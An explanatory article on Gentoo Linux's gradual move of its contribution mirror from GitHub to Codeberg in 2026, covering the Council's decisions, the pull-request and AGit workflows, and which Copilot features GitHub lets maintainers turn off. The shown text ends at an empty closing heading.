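# Gentoo's move from GitHub to Codeberg over Copilot

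## What Gentoo announced in January and February 2026

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of free programs. Most distributions ship those programs ready-made, but Gentoo's users mostly build them from source code on their own machines, with the options they prefer. In January 2026 the project said it planned to move part of its work away from GitHub, the website where most free software projects work with their contributors. The main reason it gave was the way GitHub promotes its AI assistant, Copilot. In February it opened a first copy of its code on Codeberg, a smaller site. Gentoo had not left GitHub at that point, although some of the press reported that it had.

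### Ebuilds, repositories and forges

Gentoo users usually build programs, such as the text editor nano, from source instead of downloading them ready-made. Gentoo's installer uses an ebuild, a text file that contains the instructions for fetching, building and installing one version of a program. When a new version of nano is released, somebody has to write a new ebuild for it. The dispute with GitHub is about how that file gets from its writer to other users.

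Gentoo keeps its ebuilds in a repository, which contains a project's files and the full history of changes to them, recorded by a program called git. Gentoo's main repository holds the current ebuild for nano, for example, and a record of who edited it and when. Git copies the history along with the files, so the same repository can exist in many places, and a project has to say which copy is official. Gentoo's official copy, or primary repository, is on its own servers at git.gentoo.org. A mirror is a copy on another site that is updated automatically. If a developer corrects the nano ebuild on Gentoo's servers, the correction also appears in the mirror on GitHub.

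A forge, such as GitHub, is a website that hosts repositories and provides tools for proposing, discussing and reviewing changes. An outsider can create a fork, her own copy of a repository, and edit it as she likes. If she updates the nano ebuild in her fork and wants Gentoo to have the update, she opens a pull request to submit it to a maintainer, who can accept it into the project. The GitHub mirror of the main ebuild repository, which Gentoo labels as a mirror, has about 1,900 forks.

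GitHub is the largest code-hosting site, and most potential contributors to free software already have an account there. Microsoft has owned it since 2018.

Copilot is GitHub's family of AI assistants, which complete code, review pull requests, and act as agents that write issues and code changes. In 2021, GitHub introduced the first of them, which suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types.

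Codeberg e.V., a non-profit association in Berlin, runs the code-hosting site Codeberg. The site uses Forgejo, free code-hosting software that anyone may install and modify.

### The two announcements

Gentoo published its review of 2025 on 5 January 2026, and Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub Over 'Attempts to Force Copilot Usage'* reprinted the passage on GitHub that week. Gentoo wrote that it "currently considers and plans" to move its repository mirrors and pull requests to Codeberg, mostly because of "the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our ...". It did not specify which GitHub features it meant. The phrase "considers and plans" leaves unclear whether Gentoo had decided to move, but it fairly describes the situation at the time. Gentoo added that it continues to host its own primary repository and bug tracker and "has no plans to change that".

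The second text, a short news post of 16 February, announced a new mirror of the main ebuild repository on Codeberg, gentoo/gentoo, and invited contributors to send pull requests there "as an alternative to GitHub". Gentoo promised to add its other repositories later but gave no date. The post also described the mirror as part of "a gradual migration away from GitHub", as quoted in heise online's *Too much Copilot*.

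The February post does not mention Copilot. Readers learned the reason for the move through reporters, who took it from Gentoo's January review. It's FOSS's *Gentoo Takes the First Step to Ditch Microsoft Copilot-Infested GitHub* quoted the review's sentence about Copilot below the news of the mirror. PC Gamer's *After Microsoft couldn't keep its AI hands to itself* also cited Microsoft's demand for training data, which the January sentence does not mention.

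### What moved and what stayed

| | Official arrangement before 16 February 2026 | Arrangement from that day |
|---|---|---|
| Primary repository | Gentoo's own servers | No change |
| Bug tracker | Gentoo's own servers | No change |
| Mirror of the main ebuild repository | GitHub | GitHub and Codeberg |
| Pull requests to that repository | Through GitHub | Through GitHub or Codeberg |
| Mirrors of Gentoo's other repositories | GitHub | GitHub, with Codeberg to follow |

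Gentoo added a mirror on Codeberg and a second way to submit pull requests, and did not shut anything down. On 17 February, contributors could still use GitHub exactly as they had on the 15th.

The headline "Gentoo leaves GitHub" is inaccurate as a report of what happened. heise online's title was almost as strong, saying that Gentoo "switches from GitHub to Codeberg", though the article called this "a first step" a few lines later. It's FOSS, which put the first step in its headline, and Slashdot, which used the verb "plans" in January, were more accurate. The strong headline is partly right about the direction, because Gentoo wrote of migrating away from GitHub and did not present Codeberg as a permanent addition to it. But even a finished migration would remove only the mirror and the pull requests that come through it, because the official code was on Gentoo's own servers all along.

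Gentoo had removed some mirrors from GitHub a few months earlier, for reasons unrelated to Copilot. In October 2025 Michał Górny (2025), in *Cache-enabled sync mirrors only for official repos*, announced that Gentoo would stop providing mirrors of third-party ebuild repositories, which people outside the project maintain. It would remove them on 30 October and keep only a small official set, including the main repository. Górny attributed the change to rising maintenance costs and complexity. The removal caused a large drop in the number of Gentoo's repositories on GitHub that autumn.

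### How Gentoo took the decision

Gentoo's developers elect a Council of seven each year to decide matters that affect the whole distribution, while separate trustees have looked after money and trademarks. Gentoo has no company behind it that could order the move to Codeberg. The Council meets in a text chat on the second Sunday of each month. According to the summary of the first meeting of the 2025–26 Council (Gentoo, 2025), a call for agenda items goes out two weeks ahead and the agenda one week ahead, and members hold their major discussions on a mailing list before they meet. The summaries are public, so readers can follow the Codeberg decision month by month.

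In June 2018, the month Microsoft announced that it was buying GitHub, some subscribers to Gentoo's mailing lists began suggesting alternatives, and one offered to host a replacement himself. Matthias replied impatiently on the project's behalf that Gentoo kept its critical infrastructure on its own servers and that the GitHub mirror was "merely a convenience tool". The project had chosen GitHub for its 30 million users, he wrote, so "talking about alternatives is completely missing the mark". Gentoo's index of its project list shows a thread of at least 20 messages about Copilot in July 2022, titled "rfc: github's copilot feature" (rfc means "request for comments").

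The thread that led to the move, "The future of Gentoo on GitHub", began on 23 June 2025, while developers were voting for a new Council. It also ran to at least 20 messages. The election results came out on 30 June. Four days later, Górny (2025), one of the new members, asked in *Council meeting 2025-07-13* for the topic to be put on the new Council's first agenda. He wanted "some initial decision whether this goal is worth pursuing", and in particular a decision on whether Gentoo should officially ask Codeberg whether it would host the repositories through which the public contributes.

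All seven Council members attended the meeting on 13 July. Gentoo's repository is demanding to host, so they wanted to know that Codeberg was comfortable with the load before sending anyone there. They asked whether a read-only copy should stay on GitHub, and whether GitHub would let them turn off pull requests. They also had some concern about having too many channels, because changes already reached Gentoo through the bug tracker, the mailing list, private mail and GitHub. Running more services on Gentoo's own machines was not a workable alternative at the time. The Council then voted unanimously to contact Codeberg about hosting the mirror "for the purpose of accepting contributions".

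That motion committed Gentoo to making an enquiry. It is the only formal vote on the matter in the Council's records for that July and for October 2025 to March 2026. Codeberg's board had replied by the October meeting. According to Gentoo (2025), the board said the size of the repository was no immediate problem if the activity was in good faith. Council members agreed to prepare a trial in which reviewers would handle pull requests on both sites and favour Codeberg where they could. They took no vote because nobody objected to starting. They required the automated checks that test each proposed ebuild to work with Codeberg before the trial could begin.

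From then on, the migration was a standing item at meetings but took up little time. By November, someone had filed an entry for it in the bug tracker (Gentoo, 2025). In December, Górny credited most of the work to a contributor who goes by laumann. In a note appended to the summary, he reported that the software for merging Codeberg pull requests was now working (Gentoo, 2025).

The Council next met on 11 January, six days after the review appeared. According to the full chat log published by Gentoo (2026), people were starting to use Codeberg for changes that did not need the automated checks, which were still missing there. A query during the meeting found that 19 developers had registered a Codeberg username with the project. That was roughly a fifth of the developers, judging by the 100 the Council budgeted for when it discussed buying security keys at the same meeting. Members spent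 a few minutes on the migration. They were also pleased that the review, helped by the news of the migration, had spent most of the day at the top of Hacker News and had just reached Slashdot.

According to Gentoo's (2026) summary for 8 February, the Council again heard that the work was in progress, and somebody suggested "encouraging broader Codeberg use". The news post followed eight days later. It is better read as that encouragement than as the point when Gentoo decided to move or first used Codeberg, since developers had been trying out the new route for at least five weeks. By 8 March, Gentoo (2026) reported that the migration was going well, but that Codeberg had asked the project to disable forks of its main repository.

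### The reasons on record

The review gives one sentence of reasons for the move. The July summary gives more, with a different emphasis. Górny told the Council that Gentoo had gone to GitHub because contributors liked it, but that the general impression was that the site had since deteriorated. He complained that the interface was heavy on the browser and made reviewing changes cumbersome, and that AI, "a.k.a. Copilot", was "being pushed everywhere". He added that a growing number of developers and contributors refused to deal with GitHub at all. He said Codeberg was closer to free software principles and had an interface resembling GitHub's old one.

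Copilot was one complaint among several in July and "mostly" the reason in January. Gentoo's wording also became stronger, from GitHub pushing Copilot "everywhere" to GitHub trying to "force" it on Gentoo's own repositories. Copilot may have become more of a nuisance over those six months. The January passage also comes from a review of the whole year, for which a Council member had asked everyone in December to collect material, so its author may have shortened a longer list to the item that annoyed people most. The Council's record between October and February offers little evidence either way. Its entries on the migration cover repository size, automated checks and documentation and never mention Copilot, but they are progress reports and didn't need to repeat the motives.

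The complaint about people who refuse to use GitHub may have mattered more than its place at the end of the list suggests. The whole case for the mirror in 2018 was that nearly everyone who might contribute was already on GitHub. A mirror meant for contributors' convenience is hard to defend on those grounds once some of them refuse to use it. The two complaints are probably connected, though the summary doesn't give these people's reasons for avoiding GitHub.

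Gentoo was not cutting all ties with Microsoft. The review that announced the plan to leave GitHub also announced weekly Gentoo images for the Windows Subsystem for Linux, Microsoft's way of running Linux inside Windows. At the November meeting, the Council discussed what to do if funding failed for the lab that houses some of Gentoo's machines. One participant said Microsoft was willing to talk about hosting because Flatcar, another Linux system, depends on Gentoo. The meeting summary records no objection. The complaints in July were all about what GitHub had become like to use, not about Microsoft's ownership of it.

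## How a change reaches Gentoo through a mirror

On 4 April 2026 a contributor with the username DarthGandalf opened pull request number 516 on Codeberg, titled "dev-util/bear: add 4.1.1", to offer Gentoo an ebuild for version 4.1.1 of Bear. Bear is a small tool that records how a program compiles, so that editors and code checkers can interpret the code. Gentoo's *Pull Requests*, a page on the project's package site, lists the pull request. A year earlier, the contributor would probably have submitted the same ebuild through GitHub, and it would have ended up in the same primary repository.

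### Preparing the update and sending it through GitHub

The contributor prepares the ebuild on their own machine, whichever forge they send it to afterwards. Gentoo puts the version number in an ebuild's file name, so the contributor copies the previous ebuild to bear-4.1.1.ebuild and updates anything the new release has changed, such as the list of other programs it needs, though often nothing needs editing. The contributor also records a checksum of the new source archive in the package's Manifest file, so that users' machines can reject a download that doesn't match. They then build and install the program to see whether it works.

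Anyone can read Gentoo's repositories anonymously, but outsiders cannot write to the primary repository, so getting the file to Gentoo takes more steps. Gentoo mirrors some of its repositories on GitHub to make contributing easier. Outsiders cannot write to the GitHub mirror either, but they can write to a fork of it.

*GitHub Pull Requests*, an older guide from Gentoo's wiki, describes the steps. The contributor downloads the mirror with its history, creates a fork on GitHub, and registers the fork in git as a place to send changes. The contributor then creates a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, which the guide names after the package. After saving the new ebuild on that branch as a commit (a recorded change with a message), the contributor uploads the branch to the fork and opens a pull request from it to "master", the main branch of Gentoo's mirror.

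Gentoo's copyright policy requires the commit message to include a sign-off, a line in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the work under the project's licence.

A version update is about the easiest contribution an outsider can make. New packages are harder to get accepted. In a 2024 copy, Gentoo's guide *Creating GitHub Pull Requests* said the project did not have enough people to handle "the flood of new packages". It advised newcomers to send new packages instead to GURU, a separate repository that users maintain together.

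### Assignment, checks and review

Gentoo has thousands of packages and about a hundred developers, so a script works out who should look at an update to Bear. Each package has a file named metadata.xml that lists its maintainers. The script checks which packages the pull request changes and matches their maintainers to GitHub accounts. It then notifies them in a comment and labels the pull request "assigned". The script runs every four minutes, according to *Project:GitHub/Pull requests*, Gentoo's instructions for developers. Gentoo marks the surviving copy as outdated, so the interval may have changed.

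The script takes the maintainers' names from the metadata.xml already in Gentoo's repository, so a contributor cannot redirect a request by editing that file in the pull request. If a package has no maintainer, the request goes to the Proxy Maintainers project, a group of developers who look after packages on behalf of people without write access. The script skips a pull request if it touches packages with more than five different sets of maintainers, because notifying all of them would be spam.

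If none of a package's maintainers has a GitHub account, the script marks the package as non-assignable, and Gentoo tells whoever wants to merge the change to reach the maintainers some other way. This rule is relevant to the complaints the Council heard in July 2025, because every developer who refuses on principle to use GitHub makes the GitHub route a little worse for contributors, which is a practical problem for the project.

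While the contributor waits for a person, a second script runs the automated checks. It runs pkgcheck, which inspects ebuilds for mistakes without building anything, on the whole repository. This takes longer than checking only the packages the pull request touches, but it finds indirect damage. For example, removing an old version of a library can break another package that still needs it. If pkgcheck finds errors, the script compares them with the version of the repository the contributor started from and reports which errors are new and which were already there.

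According to the instructions, the script handled one pull request every 20 minutes, or at most 72 a day. Gentoo warns developers that the script reports only severe problems and can miss subtle ones. A clean result for Bear would mean that the ebuild is well formed and its dependencies exist, but would not show whether Bear 4.1.1 compiles.

Anyone may review a pull request, but the reviews do not bind the assigned maintainer. Gentoo asks reviewers to match their demands to the size of the change. A reviewer of a version update should not ask the contributor to fix minor faults that the previous ebuild already had, whereas a new ebuild should be of top quality before it is merged. For something as small as a typo, the reviewer should leave a comment and let the developer who merges the change fix it.

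### Why developers don't press the merge button

Gentoo instructs its developers never to use GitHub's "Merge pull request" button, which maintainers of most GitHub projects would press at this point. Gentoo's GitHub repository is a mirror, so the next update from Gentoo's servers would discard the change. The developer has to add Bear's new ebuild to the primary repository, and Gentoo's servers then copy it to GitHub.

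GitHub offers every pull request as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The developer downloads the patch and applies it to a local copy of the primary repository with `git am`, a git command written for emailed patches. The command credits the contributor as the commit's author and separately records the developer who applied the patch, so Gentoo can later count how much of its work came from outside.

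Gentoo's use of `git am` goes back to an argument about keeping the commit history tidy. In the first years after Gentoo moved to git, developers often accepted pull requests with merge commits, which join a contributor's branch to the main history as a side line. Patrice Clement, a Gentoo developer, objected on the gentoo-dev mailing list. He wrote that because each contributor starts from a different point in the history, the side lines overlap until the log looks like a messy London Tube map. He thought merge commits made sense for the Linux kernel, where they show which branch a body of work came from, but not for Gentoo, where outside contributions were mostly casual. Gentoo's instructions still allow a true merge where there is a good reason, but they include the warning "expect a long bikeshed", meaning a drawn-out argument over something trivial.

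Clement had written a tool for the job, pram, and the message was partly an advertisement for it. When a developer types `pram` and the pull request number, the tool fetches the patch, opens it in an editor for any last corrections, and prompts for confirmation before applying it. Gentoo's developers now have a rewritten version, *PRam*, which also checks for the contributor's sign-off. Applying patches with `git am` works less well than git's other methods when somebody else has changed the same lines in the meantime, but this hardly matters for a new file like bear-4.1.1.ebuild.

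*PRam* also adds a "Closes:" line with the pull request's address to the commit message. Applying a patch creates a new commit with a new identifier, so GitHub can't match the commit that arrives in the mirror to the one in the contributor's fork. Instead, it uses the "Closes:" line to find the pull request and close it. The pull request then appears as closed rather than merged, and newcomers can mistake this for a rejection even though Gentoo accepted their work.

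The developer first has to get the commit onto Gentoo's server. In the older guide, the developer signs the commit with a personal cryptographic key and then runs `git push --signed`, which also signs the upload so that the server can check who sent it. The developer also takes responsibility for the content. Under Gentoo's rules, developers may merge a pull request only if they would have been allowed to make the same change themselves, and they may need permission if another developer maintains the package. Once git.gentoo.org accepts the push, the mirrors update and users can get the new version of Bear.

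Contributors use GitHub only to discuss and submit patches. Neither GitHub nor anyone who controls Gentoo's account there can put an ebuild into the primary repository, so Gentoo could add Codeberg as a second forge while still using GitHub.

### The same update through Codeberg

For Codeberg, Gentoo's February post recommends AGit, in which the contributor needs no fork. Forgejo's *AGit Workflow Usage* likens it to the workflow of Gerrit, an older code review system. The contributor prepares the ebuild exactly as before, in a local copy of Gentoo's repository, and registers Gentoo's own mirror on Codeberg as a place to send changes, here under the nickname "codeberg". One command then uploads the work and opens the pull request:

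`git push codeberg HEAD:refs/for/master -o topic="bear-4.1.1"`

The first part, `git push codeberg`, sends commits to Gentoo's repository on Codeberg. This would normally fail because the contributor doesn't have write access, but the rest of the command makes it work.

`HEAD` is git's name for the latest commit on the contributor's current branch. The part after the colon, `refs/for/master`, is the destination, but no branch of that name exists. Forgejo treats any upload to an address beginning with `refs/for/` as a request to open a pull request against the branch named in the last part, here `master`. The upload doesn't change the master branch. Forgejo stores the new commits in the same repository under the pull request's number, and a reviewer can fetch them with that number whether or not the contributor used a fork.

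The `-o` introduces a push option, which is information that git sends to the server along with the commits. Forgejo uses push options for details that a contributor would otherwise type into a web form, such as the title. The `topic` option names the set of changes so that Forgejo can group later pushes with it. If a reviewer asks for a second commit that removes an old version of Bear, the contributor makes the commit and repeats the command with the same topic, and Forgejo adds the commit to pull request 516. Pushing with a different topic would open a new pull request.

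If the reviewer finds a mistake in the new ebuild, the contributor rewrites the original commit, because Gentoo's developers prefer one correct commit to a faulty one followed by a repair. Git gives the rewritten commit a new identifier. Forgejo refuses uploads that would drop commits it already has, to prevent accidental loss of work, so the contributor adds `-o force-push=true` to the command to confirm that the replacement is deliberate.

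AGit is closer to ordinary git than it looks to people who learned to contribute on GitHub. Forgejo's *Agit Setup* (2022) traces the feature to version 1.13 of Gitea, from which Forgejo descends. But AGit is harder for newcomers, who have to be comfortable on the command line and remember the topic. On GitHub they can edit an ebuild and open a pull request in the browser. Tools that hide some of this work have begun to appear. Gentoo's *pull requests* page for one of them, agitjo, describes it as a way to manage such requests from the text editor Emacs.

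After the push, the two routes are the same again. A developer reviews the pull request, applies the commits to a local copy of the primary repository, signs them and pushes them to git.gentoo.org. Codeberg's merge button is useless here for the same reason as GitHub's.

### Why AGit takes less space

Gentoo's post describes AGit as more space efficient than forking. It saves space on Codeberg's disks, since contributors have to download the repository either way. In 2024, Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open source repositories, put Gentoo's repository on GitHub at 2.11 GB and counted 1,915 forks. To estimate the saving, suppose the same number of people each sent one change through Codeberg, and allow 50 KB per change, which is generous for a short text file and its history entry.

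| | Calculation | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| A full fork for each contributor | 1,915 × 2.11 GB | about 4,040 GB |
| AGit | 1,915 × 50 KB | about 0.1 GB |

The first figure is a worst case, which assumes that each fork is a complete copy and that nobody deletes one after use. GitHub can handle thousands of forks because it doesn't duplicate their shared history. When Guix, another free software distribution, discussed moving to Codeberg, each fork there took up its own disk space. In Guix's *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg*, one participant worried that a tenfold increase in contributors would bring the project's forks to 10 TiB, when everything on Codeberg came to about 12 TiB. By that measure, Gentoo's forks would have taken up nearly a third as much space as the whole site.

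The calculation makes it easy to see why Codeberg asked Gentoo in March 2026 to disable forks of its main repository. With forks disabled, outsiders can open pull requests there only through AGit, which is otherwise just recommended.

### The mirrors that users' machines read

Pull requests concern a few hundred people, but every Gentoo user needs a fresh copy of the ebuilds from time to time, and those updates come through different mirrors. An ebuild is a small program that the package manager has to run to find out what the package depends on. Running every ebuild in the repository on each user's machine would be slow, so Gentoo works out the dependencies in advance and publishes them with the ebuilds as a metadata cache. The repository that developers work in lacks this cache, which is why the older guide describes updating directly from that repository as "not fully functional".

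Users can get the prepared version with rsync, an older program for copying files, or with git from the GitHub organisation gentoo-mirror. The mirror that takes pull requests is in a different GitHub organisation, gentoo, and a change to one need not affect the other.

In June 2024 Gentoo had 466 repositories in gentoo-mirror, most of them personal collections of ebuilds unrelated to the official distribution. Górny had started the service more than ten years earlier with shell scripts on a server donated by a user. In March 2025 he told the developers' mailing list that he had had enough. In *The uncertain future of repository mirrors*, Górny (2025) described the service as still "a bunch of hacks glued together". Scripts crashed at random and filled his mailbox with failure reports. The log repositories sometimes grew large enough to bring down Gentoo's infrastructure. He proposed to keep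 only the main repository and GURU.

The thread ran to 28 messages. Jay Faulkner, another participant, was mildly surprised that Górny had not listed free hosting by somebody else among the reasons for the mirrors, and asked whether Gentoo's own servers could take the extra traffic. Górny replied that most of the repositories were not on Gentoo's git server. Their owners kept them elsewhere and Gentoo only copied them. He added that git incompatibilities between Codeberg and GitHub were already causing trouble. The thread about leaving GitHub began three months later.

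The October 2025 notice was slightly milder than the proposal and kept the KDE and science repositories as well. Gentoo also stopped running automated checks on third-party repositories. Users who had added one through GitHub had to switch to its owner's address. Górny chose to delete the mirrors rather than freeze them so that anyone who had missed the notice would get an error instead of unknowingly continuing to use old ebuilds.

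The main sync mirror is harder to move to Codeberg because it is large and users' machines read it far more often than contributors read the development mirror. Gentoo's developers have reportedly been reluctant to put that load on a host funded by donations. Deleting the GitHub mirrors would also break syncing for anyone who still gets updates from them, a risk raised in 2022.

Gentoo can send its contributors to Codeberg and leave its users' downloads where they are, but it may then continue to rely on GitHub for distribution while trying to leave it. Guix could not separate the two, because its users update from the same repository that its developers work in. The participant who worried about forks therefore also worried about every user's downloads.

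### How much comes from outside

Gentoo's review of 2025 counted 112,927 commits to the main ebuild repository, or about 309 a day. Of these, 9,396 (about 8%) came from 377 people who were not Gentoo developers. They averaged 25 commits each, although such averages usually combine a few very active contributors with many who commit only once.

The number of pull requests was different, since one request can contain many commits. Some outside work never passes through a forge, because people also attach patches to reports in Gentoo's bug tracker, and *PRam* can apply those too. Developers also open pull requests, and Gentoo encourages them to do so before removing a package, just to run the automated checks. The 8% is therefore only a rough guide to what depended on GitHub.

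The move could do only limited damage in the short run. Developers push straight to git.gentoo.org, so more than nine tenths of the commits would have continued even if every outside contributor had given up on the day Gentoo changed forges. The loss would show later, because a volunteer project recruits new developers from the people who send it patches.

### How far the move had got by late 2026

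Pull request numbers are the best measure of activity on Codeberg. Gentoo lists number 269 on 9 March 2026, number 426 on 26 March and number 516 on 4 April, an increase of 247 in 26 days, or between nine and ten a day. Forgejo numbers bug reports and pull requests in one series, but Gentoo keeps its bugs in its own tracker, so nearly all of these should be pull requests. Within seven weeks of the announcement, contributors were submitting changes through Codeberg daily. The backlog on GitHub was much larger. Ecosyste.ms counted 748 open items there in 2024.

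The labels on the same three requests give some idea of which tools worked. The update to Bear was labelled "assigned" and "self-maintained", which means that the person who sent it maintains the package. Number 426, which changes packages all over the repository, and number 269, which changes code that many ebuilds share, were both labelled "need assignment". The script on GitHub would have left requests like these for a person to assign, so Gentoo seems to have carried its assignment rules over to Codeberg mostly intact. The package site displays Codeberg pull requests beside the packages they affect. Merging had worked since December 2025.

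Automatic assignment also requires developers to have Codeberg accounts, and few had registered one by January. Codeberg still lacked the pkgcheck checks that month, too.

Other repositories moved more slowly. It's FOSS reported in February that they would follow "in the coming months", but in July 2026 Gentoo still had a full set of mirrors on GitHub, including GURU and Portage, the program that installs packages. The main GitHub mirror had about 2,200 forks by then, some 300 more than in 2024. It also kept receiving updates after the Codeberg mirror opened. Chromium, Google's open source browser project, keeps a copy of the GitHub mirror, and in late February that copy was picking up new Gentoo commits within the hour.

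A live mirror does not have to accept pull requests, and in 2025 the Council asked whether GitHub would let Gentoo turn them off. The July listing does not show whether Gentoo had done so. By April, however, the project's package site was inviting people to send pull requests through Codeberg and no longer mentioned GitHub.

### Who pays for the primary servers

This arrangement's independence depends on git.gentoo.org, but the phrase "Gentoo's own servers" overstates what the project has. The project runs largely on machines, rack space and connections that sponsors provide, and maintains only a few vital machines itself, according to Rudra (2026) in *Gentoo Needs Your Help! Several Sponsors Have Pulled Out*. Donations cover some of the remaining costs.

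On 7 October 2026 Gentoo appealed for new infrastructure sponsors. *Gentoo Is Looking for Infrastructure Sponsors* (Hall, 2026) reported that several sponsors that had supported it for years had to stop during 2026. Gentoo would accept a virtual machine with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and 25 GB of storage, less than an ordinary laptop has. It would also accept the use of older servers that a company no longer needs, as long as Gentoo controls the operating system and gets notice before it has to move its services. It strongly prefers sponsors whose goals fit its own.

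Gentoo mostly needs rack space outside the United States, but it can take delivery of donated machines only inside the country, so a European company with a spare server would have to host it as well. Gentoo is moving services to the cloud where it can, but Hall quotes the project as saying that many of them are monolithic, which makes them hard to split across rented machines.

Moving from GitHub to Codeberg doesn't help with this problem, because both sites carry only mirrors. The move may make the appeal more pressing, since a project that doesn't want to depend on Microsoft's free hosting has more reason to maintain its own servers. Neither Hall nor Rudra identifies the sponsors that left or the machines Gentoo lost with them. Gentoo's sponsor page still listed Oregon State University's Open Source Lab, CDN77, HP and Hetzner on 8 October, though Rudra cautioned that the project might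 not have updated it yet.

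## How Copilot appears in a GitHub repository and what maintainers can turn off

In the passage Slashdot reprinted, Gentoo complained of "continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories" but never listed them. By January 2026, a project on GitHub could encounter Copilot in buttons and prompts on GitHub's pages, in issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and requests), as a reviewer of pull requests, and as an agent that writes pull requests. Gentoo may have meant any or all of these.

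"Force" can also mean several things here. GitHub can show people a feature they never asked for, leave a feature on until somebody finds the setting and turns it off, or provide no such setting, so that a maintainer who objects has to accept the feature or leave. Some of these complaints are much more serious than others, and GitHub changed enough settings during 2026 that a complaint that was fair in January could be out of date by the autumn.

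### Buttons and prompts

By January 2025, after GitHub launched a free version of Copilot, users who had no interest in it were seeing a Copilot button and a prompt box on their pages. In a forum thread titled *How do I disable Copilot?*, GitHub acknowledged "the confusion a Copilot button appearing on your GitHub page might have caused" and explained how to hide the button. On 19 January, sethmlarson.dev's *Disabling Copilot on GitHub* (2025) called the option to hide the home-page prompt the first GitHub feature its author had enjoyed in months.

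One user complained in *How do I disable Copilot?* that the setting had not carried over from the website to the mobile app. They also found the wording a mess, with "Show Copilot" in one place, "Hide Copilot" in another, and a toggle that had to be off for Copilot to be on.

In documentation from July 2026, GitHub describes a broader account setting, "Show Copilot", which turns off all Copilot features on the site. Some people could not find it, including heidi-holappa, who followed the instructions and reported in *Documentation on fully disabling Co-pilot in Github is deprecated* that the settings page had no such control. According to GitHub's instructions, people whose employer or organisation provides their Copilot licence don't see the option. That may explain the problem, but heidi-holappa didn't mention the type of account in the bug report.

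Another way to turn off Copilot is to ask GitHub's support staff. In *Disabling GitHub Copilot in 6 simple steps and 6 weeks waiting* (2026), a programmer describes doing this after getting monthly emails saying that his Copilot access had been renewed, though he had never wanted it. His settings page showed Copilot as disabled only after six weeks and several reminders.

All of these settings apply to individual accounts. If a Gentoo developer hides Copilot in her own account, that doesn't change what contributors see when they visit Gentoo's mirror, and the documentation describes no way for a project to remove the buttons for its visitors. However, the buttons don't add anything to the repository by themselves, and anyone can ignore them.

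### Copilot as a reviewer

Copilot's code reviews do appear in the repository, as comments on pull requests. GitHub made them generally available in April 2025. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025), over a million developers had used them in little more than a month of public preview. Someone with a paid Copilot plan selects Copilot from the menu of reviewers, as they would a colleague. Copilot then posts comments under its own name, often with a correction that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. It also assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but by default this doesn't count towards the project's required approvals.

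According to GitHub's documentation as of October 2026, Copilot by default reviews a pull request only when somebody requests a review. A user can have Copilot automatically review every pull request she opens, and the owners of a repository or organisation can have it do the same for every pull request from people who have Copilot. Copilot posts a review if either setting is on, even if the other is off.

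Copilot can therefore review pull requests in a project whose maintainers never asked for it. Suppose that the contributor who updates Gentoo's nano ebuild pays for Copilot and has switched on automatic reviews of her own work. When she opens the pull request on Gentoo's GitHub mirror, Copilot comments on it. If she has also chosen to have new pushes reviewed, she triggers another review each time she corrects her commit, and GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat comments that somebody has already resolved or voted down. GitHub charges her an estimated $0.25 to $5 for a review at the default level of effort. Gentoo isn't charged, but a maintainer has to spend time reading past the comments. scivision.dev's *Disable GitHub Copilot Pull Request review* warns that such comments can be "surprising and unwanted" in other people's projects.

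By October 2026, organisation owners and repository administrators could restrict Copilot reviews to "authorized users". Other people then no longer see Copilot in the reviewer menu, and the automatic reviews from their personal settings don't run in that repository. The restriction is off by default, so outsiders can still use Copilot reviews there unless somebody turns it on. The documentation doesn't include the date GitHub introduced the restriction. Users were still complaining in September 2025 that they could not disable Copilot reviews, so Gentoo may not have had the option when it wrote its review of the year.

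The clearest case of GitHub adding Copilot by default came six months after Gentoo's complaint. On 20 July 2026 GitHub released Code Quality, a service that checks code for reliability and maintainability. When an owner enabled it, GitHub also created a rule that requested a Copilot review of every pull request to the main branch, including drafts, and another review after each later push. GitHub withdrew this default on 7 August, explaining, "You told us that adding a reviewer should be your choice" (GitHub, 2026), and switched off the settings wherever nobody had edited the rule. The change affected only customers on two of GitHub's plans who had chosen to enable Code Quality, so it is no evidence about Gentoo's repositories, though it makes Gentoo's description of GitHub's habits easier to believe.

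### Issues drafted with Copilot

On 19 May 2025 GitHub announced a public preview in which Copilot drafts issues. The user describes the problem in a few words or uploads a picture, and Copilot fills in the project's form. GitHub hoped to turn the task "from a chore into a breeze", according to the announcement quoted by Slashdot. For a while GitHub also showed a line inviting users to "Save time by creating issues with Copilot".

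Maintainers had trouble telling which issues came from Copilot. *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2025) reports that neither GitHub's website nor its API reliably identified them. A project that refused machine-written reports had to guess from the style. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells security tools to developers, but her account relies mostly on maintainers' public statements.

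GitHub issues matter little to Gentoo, which takes bug reports in its own tracker. GitHub lets a project turn issues off. Since June 2026 an administrator can also keep them on but allow only people with write access to create them. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) specifies that this restriction also applies to issues created through Copilot. Both settings also shut out people who write their own reports.

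### The agent that opens pull requests

GitHub announced its coding agent, which it now calls Copilot cloud agent, on the same day in May 2025. A user assigns it an issue or types a request, and it works on the code unattended. The agent then opens a draft pull request and revises it in response to comments.

According to GitHub's documentation from September 2026, the agent is on by default for individual subscribers to a paid plan, while on the business plans an administrator must enable it first. Separately, the agent is available in nearly every GitHub repository unless the owners have opted out, even if they have never used Copilot. Of all the features, the agent best fits Gentoo's words "for our repositories", at least if "force" means on by default.

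According to GitHub's July 2025 documentation, users need write permission in a repository to delegate work to the agent there. Outside contributors don't have that permission on Gentoo's mirror, so only Gentoo's own people could have started the agent on it. GitHub also does not allow scheduled agent runs in public repositories.

A contributor has write permission in her own fork, so she can let the agent update the nano ebuild there and then offer the result to Gentoo as her own pull request. Opting Gentoo's repositories out would not stop her, because the opt-out covers only repositories that the organisation owns. When the agent opens a pull request itself, GitHub lists Copilot as the author and can associate a human co-author with the change. But if she copies the agent's work into her own commit, or uses code that Copilot suggests in her text editor, nothing marks it as Copilot's. She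 could send either to Codeberg just as easily.

According to GitHub's instructions for enterprises, most Copilot policies apply only to people who get their licence from the organisation or enterprise that sets them. If an administrator disables the agent through such a policy, people with a personal subscription can still use it. To keep it out for everyone, the administrator has to block it separately on the repositories. People who own repositories personally have a simpler menu, where they can allow the agent in all their repositories, none, or a selection.

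### Who could turn off what in late 2026

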